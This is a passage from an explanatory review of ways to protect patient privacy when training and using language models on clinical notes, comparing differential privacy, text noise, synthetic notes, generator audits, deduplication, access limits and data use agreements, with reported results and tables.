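Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, measured how much private training reduces performance on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They trained small language models to assign 50 common diagnosis codes, using three private methods. The first added noise while training the small model. The second trained two larger models with noise, one to write synthetic notes and one to label them, then trained the small model on the labeled notes. The third used only one larger model, which wrote synthetic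 notes to match given codes.

| Method | F1 at ε = 2 | F1 at ε = 4 | F1 at ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise while training the small model | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic notes labelled by a second private model | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Synthetic notes only | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Without noise, the score was 0.52. A program that gave every patient all 50 codes would score about 0.17, so the small model learned very little from the synthetic notes alone.

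A membership inference attack had an AUROC of 0.57 on the unprotected model and about 0.5 on every protected one. Protection therefore removed a risk that was small on average, and it lowered the model's F1 by more than a third. However, these averages don't show the risk to the few patients whom an attacker could pick out almost every time, and those patients need the noise most. The scores are also weak evidence of what a better model could achieve, because these models processed only about a sixth of a typical summary.

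### One note or one patient?

Dufour and Duncan's guarantee covers each note, which is weaker than a guarantee for each patient. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for X-rays, where one patient can contribute several images.

Privacy limits add up across a patient's notes, so if ε applies to one note, the limit for a patient with k notes is kε. Patients in the Stanford and MIT study had 14 notes each on average. With ε = 1 per note, an attacker's odds for a patient with 14 notes could in theory grow by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, compared with 2.7 for a single note.

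Tests on other kinds of medical data show that this weakness has practical effects. When Knolle and colleagues trained diagnostic models with ε = 1 per record, their attack was more successful against some patients than that limit allows for a single record. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* compared per-record and per-patient guarantees on electrocardiogram models. With ε = 1 per record, training on a patient's earlier recordings still changed the predictions for a substantial share of later ones. With a per-patient guarantee, it changed the predictions for at most two later recordings, even at ε = 1,000.

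The researchers got the stronger guarantee by keeping only one recording per patient, which made the models less accurate. A hospital that kept one note per patient would lose the medical history that developers often want. It could instead keep all the notes and limit each patient's total influence on the model, but according to *PrivMedChat*, this requires more noise or less training.

Even a per-patient privacy guarantee depends on how the hospital files its notes. If Ellen Parkinson has two record numbers by mistake, the software will treat her as two people. The guarantee for her record also would not cover a note in her son Daniel's record that mentions her haemophilia.

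### Noise added to the text

Adding noise during training leaves the notes unchanged, so anyone who can open the training data can still read them. Other software alters the text itself. It represents each word as a list of numbers, adds random noise to the numbers, and picks a replacement word whose numbers are close to the result. Most words stay the same when the noise is small, but with more noise, "hip" might become "knee" or something unrelated.

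*Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on 102 intensive care notes, with ε from 8 to 1,024. These values are not comparable with those above, because here ε applies to one word at a time and the average note has about 1,050 words. The researchers acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee fades once ε exceeds 10.

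They also tried removing identifiers first, with either a named-entity tagger or a language model. Their 17 categories of identifiers included rare diseases and their treatments, so this step could hide some of the medical details that make a patient recognisable, as well as names.

With weak noise and no prior removal, the noise-adding method RANTEXT left about three-quarters of the identifiers in the notes. Only the combinations that first removed identifiers with a language model kept leakage below 10%. That model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, missed 380 of the 879 identifiers when used alone, so the noise must have hidden many of those it missed.

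The researchers measured the loss of usefulness by training classifiers on the altered notes and testing them on the originals. The two tasks were telling drugs from disorders and judging whether a drug had caused a disorder or was treating it.

| Notes used for training | ε per word | F1 for drugs and disorders | F1 for their relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
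| After removal by a language model | None | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| After removal by a language model and RANTEXT | 8 | 0.19 | Too few examples left |
| The same | 64 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same | 512 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| The same | 1,024 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Many settings gave the same score on the first task (0.1854), probably because the classifier had learned to give the same answer for every input. The collection is also small, which may explain why removing identifiers seemed to improve the classifier.

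Miranda and colleagues recommend removing identifiers first and then adding noise as a second safeguard. Their results support the first step much better than the second. No setting with noise scored above 0.51 on the first task, and reaching even that score required an ε far too high to guarantee much privacy.

### Synthetic notes

Synthetic notes are usually written by language models, and how well they protect patients depends on what the model started from. MedDeID's notes describe simulated patients, so the generator has no real record to copy. Other generators learn from real notes. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes one that first produces a list of clinical terms and then writes a note around them, section by section.

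A generator trained on real notes can memorise them. If someone asks it for a note about a patient with acquired haemophilia A and a broken hip, it may have learned from only one such patient, and the new note could repeat her details. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this memorisation, and the guarantee also covers everything the generator writes. But Dufour and Duncan's results suggest that notes generated this way may be poor training data.

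A hospital can also have a language model rewrite each real note. Sarkar and colleagues found that a close paraphrase protects the patient only slightly better than the original. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested whether better instructions would help. They generated 5,000 records of simulated patients and added 100 canary records, each with an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib". Some canaries appeared once and others up to 64 times. They then trained two language models on the records with different protections, and measured how readily each model produced the drug's name when given the start of the record or a question about the patient.

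Removing identifiers with OpenAI's Privacy Filter made little difference, because drugs are not identifiers. Adding noise during training, with differential privacy at ε = 8 per example, protected even the drugs that appeared 64 times, but made the models worse at predicting new records.

Telling a language model to replace any rare detail with a plausible false one gave the most balanced results. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the drugs stayed well hidden even after 64 copies, and the trained models predicted new records almost as well as models trained without protection.

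That measure of usefulness doesn't account for whether the rewritten facts are true. In the paper's example, the invented drug became imatinib, a cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model given a similar instruction might replace Ellen Parkinson's haemophilia with a common disease, which would give a researcher a false reason for her delayed surgery. GPT-5.5 also protected the records better than a small model that a hospital could run itself, so getting the best protection in this test would mean sending the original notes to an outside company.

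Zhao and colleagues found a simple check that a hospital could use. A second language model compared the original and rewritten records and scored their privacy, and these scores correlated closely (0.89) with leakage from models trained on the rewrites. However, rewrites that it scored higher for quality tended to produce worse models.

### Auditing the generators

Developers of synthetic records often report that a membership inference attack did no better than chance. In November 2026, Stibbe and colleagues examined how developers had tested four generators of coded hospital records, and found that the tests, though all called membership inference, had little in common.

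The test for a generator called HALO compared real patients with the synthetic records and labelled the closest half as training patients, however far they were from those records. The test for CEHR-GPT ignored the order of events and used a fixed distance threshold of 5. A difference in sex and race alone added 4 to the distance, and only 7% of records fell within the threshold.

Average results can also hide the risk to individual patients. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports that attacks performed near chance overall, but that the risk varied across records. Stibbe and colleagues therefore propose that developers audit the generator itself, one patient at a time, as researchers audit language models.

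The audit relies on canaries, in the form of a random label, A or B, in each patient's record. After training, the developer gives the generator the record and notes the probability π that it assigns to the correct label. The patient's score is μ = 2π − 1, which runs from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). A generator that has retained nothing should be confidently wrong as often as it is confidently right, so the audit calculates

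τ = (share of patients with μ above 0.95) − (share with μ below −0.95).

τ was 0.925 for the model that the researchers had deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, and −0.001 for patients outside the training data. The audit also measures how much of a patient's record the generator can continue correctly, because a retained label doesn't prove that anyone could extract a diagnosis.

The proposal is sensible, but Stibbe and colleagues have not yet set a score above which a generator is too risky to use. They tested coded records, and notes would be harder to audit because the same fact can be worded in many ways. A developer would also need to check the synthetic records, because a generator may retain something without ever outputting it.

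### Removing copied text before training

Doctors copy so much text from one note to the next that removing duplicates is an obvious precaution. Zhao and colleagues found in tests that models generally leaked a planted drug more readily the more often it appeared. They also cite earlier research in which removing duplicates substantially reduced how much training text an attacker could extract.

The software could keep the first version of a passage in a patient's record and delete later copies, including edited ones. This takes little computing time, but the remaining notes may become misleading. If Ellen Parkinson's drug list appears only in her first note, the remaining notes don't show whether she was still taking the drugs a week later.

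Many revealing passages would also stay in the training data because nobody had copied them, including most of those that Ronaghi and colleagues traced to a single patient.

### Limiting who can query the model

A hospital can keep a model on its internal network and allow only certain staff to use it. This keeps strangers out, but the most damaging prompts in Ronaghi and colleagues' tests used visit details that hospital staff can often look up. So the hospital should also record who asks the model about which patient, as it would for the medical record.

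Hiding the model's probabilities blocks the membership attacks that depend on them. Limiting the number of queries helps less, because Knolle and colleagues' attack needs only one query per record. They also point out that federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without pooling their records, does not protect against such attacks, because the attacker uses the finished model.

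Software can also block replies that copy the training notes word for word. But Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that information may remain recoverable even when exact copying is impossible. For example, a model could reveal Ellen Parkinson's haemophilia in new wording.

None of these limits apply once a developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without them. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) therefore tell researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information and to share it only under the agreement that covers the notes.

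### Running the model locally or through a company

When a hospital puts a note in a prompt, the main danger is that someone else keeps a copy. Running the model on the hospital's own computers avoids this, but the hospital must pay for and maintain the hardware, and may have to accept a less capable model.

In the Dutch comparison, GPT-4o found 65% of the identifiers and MedGemma 27B, which a hospital can run itself, found 56%. But GPT-4o made 4,848 wrong removals, compared with 399 for MedGemma. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a hosted model isn't always the better choice.

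*From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article on health law, explains why US hospitals need a business associate agreement for "virtual scribes", which use AI to help doctors with their notes. The developer is typically not a covered entity, but it is a business associate because it receives protected health information to analyse for one. Columbia University keeps a list of AI tools approved for use with protected health information, since staff can't be expected to know which companies have signed such agreements.

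Even under such an agreement, copies of a note can remain in a log of prompts and replies, a cache that speeds up repeated requests, or a queue of texts for human review. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough because of internal processing, logging or caching. It also warns that companies may change their policies without notice, so a hospital has to keep checking them.

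The hospital's own software can create the same problem. If it logs each prompt before removing the identifiers, Ellen Parkinson's name will be in a file that technicians can open. If the detector misses "Daniel", the model may repeat the name in its summary, which a doctor could then forward to people without access to the note. A hospital can reduce these risks by logging only the cleaned text, deleting the logs on a schedule and running the detector on replies as well as prompts.

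### Data use agreements and the rules for MIMIC

Ford and colleagues' low estimate of re-identification risk depends on keeping the notes in a secure research environment. The expert in an Expert Determination can also take such controls into account. But researchers have to run their software inside the environment, and a large language model may need more computing power than it offers.

A data use agreement relies more on trust. To use MIMIC, researchers must complete a training course, obtain approval and sign an agreement. They can then work with the data in the cloud, which the custodians recommend, or download it. Under the PhysioNet licence, their obligations continue after the agreement ends. A related PhysioNet licence requires researchers to report any text that might identify someone, which lets the custodians correct missed identifiers.

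These checks slow down research. According to PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), staff changes were significantly delaying approval of new users in June 2026. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has also blocked people in several countries, including China and Russia, from accessing certain datasets, to comply with US rules on bulk personal data.

PhysioNet's advice on hosted models has become stricter. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) said that the agreement forbids researchers from sending the data to third parties, including through ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. It then suggested services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, with conditions such as opting out of Microsoft's human review.

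In its 2025 notice, PhysioNet endorses no company and strongly recommends local models. Researchers who still use a cloud service must make sure that it retains nothing. PhysioNet also advises them to verify that the company doesn't train on the data or let employees review it, and to avoid any service whose practices they can't fully verify. Because PhysioNet repeats the ban on sending data to third parties in the same notice, it's not entirely clear when a cloud service is acceptable, and a cautious researcher would use a local model.

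The custodians of the MIMIC notes treat the text as sensitive even though it is already de-identified and HIPAA would not require any of these restrictions. However, PhysioNet can't see what researchers do with notes they have downloaded, so someone could paste them into a chatbot undetected. A secure environment that blocks both downloads and outside connections would prevent this.

### Matching protections to leaks

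| Protection | Missed identifier | Recognisable story | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise during training | Stays in the notes | Stays in the notes | Limits what the model retains, most reliably with a guarantee per patient |
| Noise in the text | Hides some identifiers | May hide some details, but damages clinical content | Limits what a model can learn, at a high cost in usefulness |
| Notes about simulated patients | Avoids the problem | Avoids the problem | Avoids the problem |
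| Synthetic notes from a generator trained on real ones | Helps unless the generator copies the identifier | Helps unless the generator copies the story | Needs differential privacy or an audit of the generator |
| Replacing rare details | May replace some identifiers | Hides many details, but makes some facts false | Reduces leakage without a guarantee |
| Removing copied text | Leaves at least one copy | Leaves at least one copy | Reduces memorisation of repeated text |
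| Limits on queries | No effect on the notes | No effect on the notes | Keeps strangers out, but not staff with access |
| Local model | Keeps the identifier from outside companies | Keeps the story from outside companies | Does not change what the model retains |
| Business associate agreement and zero retention | Restricts what the company may do with the identifier | Restricts what the company may do with the story | Can forbid the company to train on the notes |
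| Secure environment or data use agreement | Reduces the number of readers | Reduces the number of readers | Helps only if the same rules cover the model |
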